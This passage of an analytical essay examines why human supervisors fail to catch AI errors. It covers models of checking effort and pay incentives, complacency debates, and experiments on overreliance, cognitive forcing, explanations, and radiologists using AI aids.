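| Joint accuracy | 85.6% | 79.6% |
| Change from working alone | −4.4 points | +19.6 points |

The AI lowers only the stronger supervisor's accuracy, even though that supervisor corrects four times as many of its errors as the weaker one. If each person's unaided mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the stronger supervisor working alone would get 90% right both on the items the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. With the AI, they get 97% right where it is right, which adds 5.6 points to overall accuracy, and 40% right where it is wrong, which subtracts 10. The weaker supervisor also loses 10 points on the items the AI gets wrong, but gains 29.6 on the rest because they would have gotten fewer of those right unaided.

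The stronger supervisor would have to correct 62% of the AI's errors to break even. If a close reading finds and fixes 90% of errors and a skim finds none, the supervisor would have to read about 69% of the outputs closely. Correcting 40% of the errors would require closely reading only 44%. The weaker supervisor comes out ahead without correcting anything, because keeping 97% of the AI's right answers already gives 77.6% accuracy.

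Neither pair achieves complementarity, where person and AI together do better than either alone. The stronger supervisor improves on the AI but not on their own work. The weaker one improves on their own work but ends just below the AI's 80%, and would do better to approve everything. A supervisor adds to the AI's accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. For this AI and this keep rate, that means correcting more than 12% of its errors. For an AI that is right 97% of the time, the threshold at the same keep rate rises to 97%, because needless changes would spoil almost as many answers as the AI gets wrong.

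The supervisors in these calculations are hypothetical, and experiments would have to show whether skilled supervisors really correct as few as 40% of an AI's errors. Joint accuracy also doesn't account for time. The stronger supervisor might accept a 4.4-point loss in accuracy to get through three times as much work.

### When the AI improves

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker with limited capacity who decides how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker knows how capable the AI is, a better AI always raises total output, because the worker spends less effort on each project and takes on more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, they put too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI lowers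 total output. If the worker underrates the AI, output still grows as the AI improves, but more slowly.

The checking rule produces a small version of the same effect. The earlier supervisor finds 90% of errors at a cost of 5 per check, and we assume they never change a right answer to a wrong one. When the AI is 80% accurate, they check everything and 98% of the final answers are right. The AI then improves to 92%, but the supervisor believes it has reached 97% and stops checking. Final accuracy falls to 92%, and the combined cost of errors and checking rises from 7 per output to 8. If they had kept checking, 99.2% of the answers would have been right, at a combined cost of 5.8.

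Giving up checking can still be the right choice when it lowers final accuracy. If the AI really had reached 97%, giving up checking would have lowered accuracy from 98% to 97% and cut the combined cost from 7 to 3. A hospital or school that looks only at accuracy would see a decline whether or not the AI had reached 97%, but would need to correct it only if the AI had not.

Not everyone who overrelies on a machine overrates it. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so Qi and Wang's mechanism can't explain their behavior. The mechanism fits better where a company has advertised a new model heavily and its staff have had little chance to see it fail. Qi and Wang propose correcting workers' beliefs, or charging workers part of the cost of using the AI so that they take on fewer projects and put more effort into each.

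### Paying people to stay attentive

The theory so far assumes that the supervisor weighs the full loss from a missed error. An employee usually bears only part of that loss, so the employer has to give them an incentive to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this becomes harder as AI improves, and called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

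The employer in this model sees whether the final answers are right but not how much effort the worker puts into checking, so it bases pay on accuracy. The AI is wrong with probability *p*, which is 1 − a in the notation above. The worker knows *p* and chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. More effort catches more errors, but each extra unit is more burdensome than the last and catches fewer additional errors. The worker cares only about pay and effort, never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and can always submit the AI's output unchanged.

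A worker who submits the AI's answers unchanged is still paid whenever the AI is right. Effort raises expected pay only on the items the AI gets wrong, which are few. In Yin and colleagues' simplest case, effort e catches a share e of the errors and costs the worker e²/2. If the AI gets a share p of the items wrong and the employer pays R for each right answer, a little more effort raises expected pay at a rate of R × p and cost at a rate of e. The worker stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, so an employer who wants effort e has to pay R = e/p. The following figures assume an effort of 0.8 and a loss of 100 per missed error.

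| AI's error rate | Reward per right answer | Expected pay per output | Worker's cost of effort | Loss prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | 3.84 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 3% | 26.7 | 26.5 | 0.32 | 2.4 |

With the weaker AI, the employer spends 3.84 to prevent a loss of 16. With the better AI, checking is still worth far more than the effort it takes, but the employer would have to spend 26.5 to prevent a loss of 2.4. Nearly all of that money would reward the worker for answers the AI got right. It is therefore rational for the employer to stop paying for checks and for the worker to stop making them.

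Yin and colleagues prove that with any fixed reward per right answer, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks don't help, because a worker who submits untouched AI output will pass nearly all of them. Under more complicated schemes, such as a bonus for a long run without errors, the pay must still grow, but the proven minimum rises much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p for a worker who is indifferent to risk. When the error rate p falls from 20% to 0.1%, 1/p grows 200-fold and its logarithm about fourfold. This minimum doesn't show that any real scheme would cost so little, but it leaves open the possibility that a well-designed bonus would cost far less than the table suggests.

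The result also depends heavily on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. In the 3% case, an employer who could fine the worker 26.7 for each error that got through would need to offer a wage of only about 0.48 per output. Ordinary employers can't impose fines 55 times the wage, but a doctor who might lose their licence or an engineer who might be sued faces something like that penalty, so the paradox probably applies more to data labellers than to them. The model also leaves out conscience and professional pride, though Bastani and Cachon don't think these are enough on their own, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Competence doesn't remove the problem either. If a skilled worker needs half as much effort, the required reward halves at every error rate but still grows as errors become rarer.

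Firms that face this problem may delay adopting a better AI, let it run unchecked and accept some failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, according to the same Wharton summary. They could also choose an AI whose weaknesses are predictable. If an AI is right 97% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, no output is worth checking under the checking rule with the original numbers. If the errors all fall in one recognisable tenth of the tasks, the AI is right only 70% of the time there, and each check there saves 27 at a cost of 5. Cachon describes knowing when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing the AI's work. A supervisor with that skill might catch more errors than a colleague while checking a tenth as many outputs.

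Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. If a share ρ of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is *b*, the worker in the simple case chooses an effort of ρ × b, however accurate the AI is. With planted errors in 5% of outputs, a bonus of 16 produces an effort of 0.8 at an expected cost of 0.64 per output, compared with 26.5 under accuracy-based pay. Workers know the error rate and the bonus in advance, so the scheme involves less deception than a secret reliance drill. They must not be able to recognize the planted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data using assumed formulas for how workers respond, so its effect on real workers is still unknown.

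Authority, like money, might give a supervisor some motivation to keep checking. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey in which an organisation may do best to leave a person in charge even when the AI would decide better, because having the decision motivates the person to pay attention. A supervisor who can only approve or reject an AI's drafts has less of this motivation than one who asks the AI for help with their own decision.

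### When less checking counts as complacency

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how their field used the word "complacency". They wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on accident investigations). They argued that reduced checking counts as complacency only if it falls below the optimal rate, so a researcher has to work out that rate first. Missed errors alone don't show that someone checked too little, because a person who can watch only one gauge at a time will sometimes miss a brief fault on another, however well they divide their attention.

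One way to test for complacency is to calculate the best way to monitor automation and compare people's behavior with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from an earlier experiment, people whose automation had consistently high reliability monitored it in a way that incurred a higher penalty. The paper rejects complacency as the explanation because their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

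Researchers can calculate an optimum, but people can still dispute both the result and the model. Reliability does not affect the best strategy in the flight simulation but is decisive in the checking rule, so the same behaviour could count as complacent under one and sensible under the other. A researcher can avoid some of these disputes by changing something that should not affect the optimum, such as the wording of a warning that gives no new information. If people then check less, at least one of the two checking rates was not optimal.

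The simple rule probably also sets the optimum too low, because it counts only the error a check might find in that one output, and the supervisor also learns from checks how accurate the AI is. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 5, checking is worthwhile under this rule if more than 5% of checks find an error, so a supervisor could reasonably stop after enough checks in a row find nothing. But if the developer then releases an update that makes the model worse, a supervisor who has stopped checking won't find out. Qi and Wang cite a related result by De Véricourt and Gurkan, whose model shows that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. An occasional check is therefore worth making even when the errors it might find would not justify it, and stopping completely is hard to defend as optimal unless someone else is auditing the AI.

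Moray and Inagaki's standard also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a missed error means a loss of 100 for the patient and 20 for the supervisor. If the AI is 80% accurate and a check catches 90% of errors, each check prevents an average loss of 18 for the patient and 3.6 for the supervisor. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 5, the supervisor does best by not checking, while the patient would want every output checked. The supervisor's choice is optimal only if the patient's losses are ignored, but calling the supervisor complacent blames them for responding sensibly to their employer's incentives.

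## Laboratory experiments on wrong advice, effort and distraction

A supervisor who can't tell whether an output is right can say "I don't know" instead of accepting or rejecting it, then ask a colleague or look the answer up. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 online participants the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong, probably because few people write about such details online.

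In experiments 1a to 3, participants with access to the AI decided for each question whether to consult it. In experiment 4, its answer appeared automatically. In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. They were not charged for answering "I don't know." The table gives right answers as a share of all six questions.

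| Experiment | Participants | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
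| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, but the wrong advice also replaced answers that people would have got right. In experiment 4, the share of right answers fell from 27% to 7% when no money was at stake, whereas swapping "I don't know" for a wrong guess would have left that share unchanged. On average, the wrong advice replaced about three of every four right answers that people would have given alone when no money was at stake, and about half when it was.

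People also became much more confident with the AI. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, people without the AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average when no money was at stake, and people with it averaged 75.9. Money narrowed the gap only a little, with averages of 37.7 and 73.5.

People offered money consulted the AI less often (4.53 times out of six in experiment 3, compared with 5.27 without the money) and answered more questions correctly when they had it. They were also somewhat more willing to admit they didn't know, most clearly in experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments. But they still followed the AI when it hurt them financially. Under the payment rule, the average participant in experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

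Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had little way of knowing that. Stronger models often got most of the same questions right, so people used to those models had some reason to expect right answers here too. The experiments show that the advice caused the errors, but not that the participants were careless. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right.

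### Problems that people could have solved

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used short reasoning problems, whose answers participants can check more easily than answers to film trivia. Each problem had a tempting wrong answer and a right one that took some thought. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer on some problems, chosen at random, and confidently state the tempting wrong answer on the others.

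People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they opened the chat on only about half of the problems. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. So they could tell right answers from wrong ones a little, but far less well than might be expected of people who get nearly half the problems right on their own.

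People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in this experiment. In a second experiment with 485 people, the score didn't predict how often people followed the assistant's advice, counting right and wrong advice together. These results are only weak evidence that competence protects a supervisor, because a general test is a poor measure of whether someone could have solved a particular problem.

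A third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback as a remedy. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned straight after each problem whether they were right. Among people who had opened the chat, the share of wrong answers they overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still accepted more than half. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% instead of 87.6%, so they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them caused the improvement.

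### The effort of correcting an error

The second *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that people correct an AI less often when doing so takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the original paper, reports a more complicated result. The researchers showed online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make on this task.

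Half the workers could reject a figure with a click. The other half also had to enter the correct value when they rejected one. As the researchers had predicted, the second group rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. But it also rejected fewer correct figures, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the workers, accuracy was the same in both groups.

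The extra work therefore seems to have made people need more doubt before rejecting a figure, without making them worse at judging it. Looking for the correct value may also have shown some people that the AI's figure was right. Whether this is good or bad depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose a cumbersome correction form lowers the catch rate from 60% to 50% and raises the keep rate from 90% to 95%. If 40 outputs in 100 are wrong, the form lets through four more errors and prevents three needless changes to right outputs. If only five in 100 are wrong, it lets through an average of half an error more and prevents almost five needless changes. It then does net harm only if a missed error is more than 9.5 times as harmful as a needless change, which it easily could be in medicine. Beck and colleagues suggest that where the effect is unwelcome, one group of people could judge the outputs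 and another could correct the ones they flag.

The kind of error mattered far more than the form did. Workers caught 82% of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that contradicted the definitions on the screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Being more diligent would not have helped much with this figure, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

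This may be why a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no noticeable effect. A bonus can make workers more attentive, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. The bonus was also small, at 75 pence, and a worker who doubts they will finish in the top tenth has little reason to try harder for it. In the other two papers, the payments that changed behaviour were for each right answer.

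About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues take this as a reason to consider attitudes when choosing reviewers. That seems premature, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours suspicion. The sceptics' advantage might shrink or reverse with a more accurate AI. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors the workers would have made on their own.

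The order of the mistakes did not matter. Workers whose first three figures were all right treated the next seven in much the same way as workers whose first three were all wrong.

### Other work to do

Participants in all of these experiments had one thing to do at a time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people in total, that used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In the version with three tasks, participants steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while an automated system monitored the aircraft's instruments for faults.

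*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same set-up in more detail, with 24 adults. A fault moved the pointer on one of four gauges away from the centre. Normally a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Each person completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions, with 16 faults in each block.

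The groups differed in whether the automation's reliability changed between blocks. In the constant group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of the people and 9 for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups noticed the computer's failures about equally often. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last two blocks, the constant group improved but still did not catch up. Both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges manually during training, so the constant group was able to do the task.

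Surprisingly, whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference within the constant group. People seem to have neglected a consistently poor system about as much as a consistently good one. But the experiment divided only 24 people among four schedules, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it and stop revising it. Automation that keeps changing would prevent this. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the experiment didn't measure what people believed about the system.

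The second experiment in the 1993 paper isolates the effect of distraction. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This shows that the failures weren't hard to see, and that people missed them only when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

Both groups were told to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but they were also warned that the automation was imperfect and that its failures were their responsibility. Moray and Inagaki's complaint about the word "complacency" has some merit here, since a person who mostly watches the task they were told to focus on isn't obviously negligent. But the variable group caught most of the failures under the same instructions.

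Another experiment in the 1992 report gives a rough idea of how much a busy person notices. Eighteen participants did two of the tasks by hand while software did the third and occasionally made a small deviation. When asked afterwards, they reported 50% of the deviations when the software was steering, 40% when it was watching the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel. They will have seen and forgotten some of the deviations they didn't report.

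Experiments on AI and divided attention have not kept up with the technology. *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm* comes fairly close to testing the two together. People were more willing to let an algorithm track moving objects on a screen when they had another task to turn to, which fits the checking rule. However, the two tasks came on separate trials, and the paper leaves doing both at once to future research.

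In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants classified ships with an automated aid and had no other task. The paper suggests that busier people may stop tracking how well the automation performs and rely on their earlier conclusions about it. Researchers could test this by comparing how the same tutor handles the same drafts and planted errors with four chats open and with one.

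### Boredom and rare errors

People can also miss things when nothing distracts them. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the 1940s, he had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Later researchers called this loss of attention over time the vigilance decrement.

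Rarity itself makes people miss more of what they are looking for. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, largely because they gave up searching sooner. Giving up early is a reasonable response to pictures that rarely contain a tool, as the checking rule would predict.

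Faults in Parasuraman's single-task simulation came about every 40 seconds and the sessions lasted half an hour, so participants had something to look at nearly all the time. Their efficient detection appears to contradict the findings above, but it doesn't show that an undistracted person would stay alert through a quiet eight-hour shift with one failure in it.

The difference between boredom and distraction matters because the remedies conflict. A distracted supervisor needs less to do, while a bored one may need more to do, shorter shifts, or planted errors that make finding a mistake less unusual. An employer who mistook boredom for distraction and took away a supervisor's other duties could make the problem worse. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong predictions as they worked through a long series of biographies, but the researchers couldn't tell whether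 boredom or growing trust was the cause. Employers would have the same difficulty identifying the cause in a real workplace.

### Time pressure

People may be short of time even when they have only one task and find it interesting. Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure in their second experiment by giving 228 of the 485 participants 30 seconds for each problem. On one problem without the assistant, 46.9% of people with unlimited time answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of those with the timer.

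Time pressure made people less likely to reach the right answer, but it didn't make them noticeably more deferential to the AI. Once they had opened the chat, people followed 74.6% of its wrong answers with unlimited time and 72.3% with the timer. The share of its right answers they followed fell from 80.3% to 67.4% with the timer, perhaps because some people ran out of time to enter an answer. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy on problems where it was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1%. Researchers who recorded only accuracy would have mistaken this drop for greater deference.

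Other experiments, including one with pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), have found that people defer to AI more under time pressure. The results may differ partly because of whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reviews two earlier studies in which people short of time tended to keep the AI's recommendation if they saw it first, and to keep their own decision if they had already made one. A deadline could therefore increase overreliance in one interface and underreliance in another.

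### Making people think first

People may accept wrong advice because they never form a view of their own. Cognitive forcing is meant to make them form one through the design of the interface. The best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), dates from before most people had used a chatbot. It asked online workers to look at a picture of a meal and choose an ingredient to replace to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right ingredient 75% of the time.

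Some workers received the AI's suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it, and the results didn't differ significantly among these three designs. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis chose the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
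| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. They were still far less accurate on those questions than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy on those by about five percentage points, from roughly 72% to 67%. People seem to have caught more of the AI's errors but lost the benefit of some good advice. That trade-off is worthwhile when a missed error is dangerous, but pointless if all errors are equally serious.

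People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not more mentally demanding. The benefits may also be uneven. On a stricter measure that also required the best substitute for the ingredient, when the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking but had no significant effect for people who don't, who presumably need the most help.

Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, which matches the 2021 result. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to AI-assisted writing, cites earlier work in which the measures that best reduced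 overreliance were often the ones people found most frustrating. Too much friction can also increase mental load and worsen performance.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer is also unlikely to suit every supervisor. It makes sense for a radiologist reading a single scan, but not for someone reviewing a 40-page document that an AI wrote in a minute, since they would have to write the document themselves. And if hurried people hold on to their first answers, those who answer first under a deadline would keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

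### Explanations that help people check

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether an AI's explanations help people see when its reasons are bad, as designers have often hoped. The AI and the participants were about equally accurate on the tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right, and didn't improve the accuracy of person and AI together.

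Language models made the problem more pressing because they can write a fluent argument for almost anything. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), groups of 16 online participants each judged the truth of 20 claims under different conditions. A model's explanation improved overall accuracy and took less time to use than retrieved passages. But when the explanation argued for the wrong verdict, people did significantly worse than those who had no help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that written explanations made people follow the AI more often, in large part on items it got wrong, and didn't meaningfully change accuracy.

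According to *AI Watchdog*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in five studies from 2023, with 731 participants, that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. The studies used mazes. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but following a drawn path is quick, and a path that goes through a wall is plainly wrong. In terms of the checking rule, such an explanation makes a check easier and more likely to find an error.

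This is a large part of why explanations in general have been disappointing. A paragraph on why a film character has a certain hairstyle gives the reader nothing to check, because every sentence in it could be as wrong as the answer. A maths tutor who sees the working can check it line by line. A reference helps if it leads directly to a passage that confirms or refutes the answer, but not if the reader has to search a long report to find that passage.

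More recent work generally supports breaking answers into checkable parts. *AI Watchdog* describes a data analysis system that made results easier to verify and steer by splitting the work into smaller goals and assumptions that people could edit. It also cites a study in which showing part of a solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the full solution reduced it more. Offering alternative answers is less promising. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two best answers helped them when the model was right but not significantly when it was wrong.

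Checkable explanations have drawbacks too. A model may have to write more for a person to read, and a person who has read ten correct steps may skim the eleventh. These explanations also protect only against errors that appear in what the model has written. A correct solution to the wrong problem will pass a line-by-line check, so an error of omission can survive careful reading.

### Volunteers and professionals

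Most participants in these experiments knew little about what they were checking. Marcoccia's participants answered just over a quarter of the questions correctly on their own, and Beck's had no training in emissions accounting. Professionals have more ways to spot an error, but because they know more of the right answers, they can also be persuaded to abandon more of them. An experiment on people who mostly don't know the answers can't show which effect is larger, so its catch rate can't simply be adjusted upwards for experts.

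Disagreeing with an AI can also be harder at work, where colleagues may want to know why someone overruled the system. In Beck's experiment, participants only had to type a number to disagree. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would reject fewer AI recommendations if they had to document and justify each rejection, which an online experiment with anonymous workers can't determine.

Training could also change the effects of time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* points out that emergency clinicians learn to make risky decisions quickly, though they are still susceptible to bias. A thirty-second limit that shocks a volunteer facing an unfamiliar puzzle may be ordinary for a clinician making a familiar decision.

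The experiments were also short. Parasuraman's participants used their automation for two hours, and most participants in the other experiments used theirs for a few minutes. Someone who has used the same AI every day for a year may know where it goes wrong and check there first, or may have stopped checking months ago.

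## Experiments with supervisors who can do the task themselves

The claim that more competent people are worse at supervising AI could mean three things. A skilled person may gain less from an AI than a novice does, because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct. They may do worse with the AI than they would alone. Or they may check its output less than a novice would. Smaller gains would be unsurprising and mostly harmless. But if skilled people usually did worse with an AI, or stopped checking it, organisations that assign their best people to supervise AI would be making a mistake.

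To tell these apart, researchers need to know how well each person does the task without the AI, but only some have measured this. Others have used years of experience, a rough guide to skill. Some have only recruited professionals, which can show that wrong advice misleads experts but not that it misleads them more than it misleads non-experts.

### Mammogram readers

The best evidence that an aid can hurt the most skilled people comes from breast cancer screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that readers don't overlook them. In 2004 Paul Taylor and colleagues published a British study of one such system. Fifty professional readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the marks and once without, and decided which women to recall for further tests.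 CAD made no significant difference on average, and Taylor's team found no evidence that it affected more and less able readers differently.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They scored each reader's skill without CAD as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. A reader who recalled 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women would score 0.6. Actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. They also graded each cancer by how many readers had missed it without CAD, and classed it as difficult if at least half had.

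The table shows the share of cancers that readers recalled without CAD, and the share that CAD marked correctly.

| | Six most skilled readers | Other 44 readers | CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 easier cancers | 92.2% | 89.8% | 82.2% |
| 15 difficult cancers | 40.4% | 29.3% | 26.7% |

With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers. The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 decisions out of 90. With CAD, these six recalled roughly 26% of the difficult cancers, slightly fewer than the other readers had recalled without CAD.

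Povyakalo and colleagues attribute the loss to how people generally respond to automated advice. CAD marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, and a reader who sees no mark on a doubtful area may take this as a sign that nothing is there. This could reduce the best readers' performance most, because they were the ones who found these cancers unaided.

Two other studies support part of this explanation. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a set of mammograms in which CAD got an unusually large share of the cancers wrong. Twenty readers who saw CAD's output recalled significantly fewer cancers than 19 other readers who didn't. In a separate study that Patient Care reported, doctors found 37.4% of the cancers that CAD left unmarked when working without CAD and 30.1% when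 working with it. For cancers that CAD marked, they found 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it. Both studies suggest that a missing mark misleads readers in general, but neither shows that it misleads the best readers more.

When Povyakalo and colleagues divided the cancers by whether CAD had marked them correctly, the six readers' loss was not significant in either group. Their statistical model put the largest losses on correctly marked cancers, which fits the explanation badly because a missing mark can't have caused those losses. But that estimate is for the single most skilled reader, so it is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

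The result for the six readers is also fragile. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between skilled and less skilled readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after looking at a plot of where CAD seemed to do harm, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. With only six readers and that much freedom to choose the groups, a confidence interval that excludes zero is weaker evidence than usual.

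Luck could also explain some of the loss. The researchers picked the six readers by their scores in the session without CAD, then used the same session as the baseline. A few of the six probably had a good day and would have done worse the second time with or without CAD. If their whole advantage on the difficult cancers had been luck, they would have dropped about 11 points from this alone. The selection of cancers would have had the opposite effect, because readers should find some of the cancers they missed in one session when they look again. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck had much influence, since readers' skill scores didn't correlate significantly with the share of cancers they recalled. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so this is weak evidence against luck.

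Finally, the analysis counts only cancers. If CAD led the six readers to recall fewer healthy women too, they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, without getting worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays for various medical conditions. The researchers varied whether a radiologist also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists assessed the same patients all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings. The researchers judged accuracy against the assessments of five experienced chest radiologists.

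The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve the group's average accuracy. The predictions helped when a radiologist was unsure and did harm when a radiologist was confident. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could make good use of some kinds of extra information.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so blind deference can't explain this result. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that this mistake alone would leave a person better off with the AI, since moving too little towards good advice is still an improvement. The harm came from a second mistake: the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

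Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises that to 60%. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 60%. The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else, and also reports 60%. The right answer is still 60%, but a radiologist who counts the two estimates as independent would arrive at 69%. If doctors treat this condition only when it is at least 65% likely, the AI has caused an unnecessary treatment even though its estimate was correct.

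Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. But if radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist with the AI's help.

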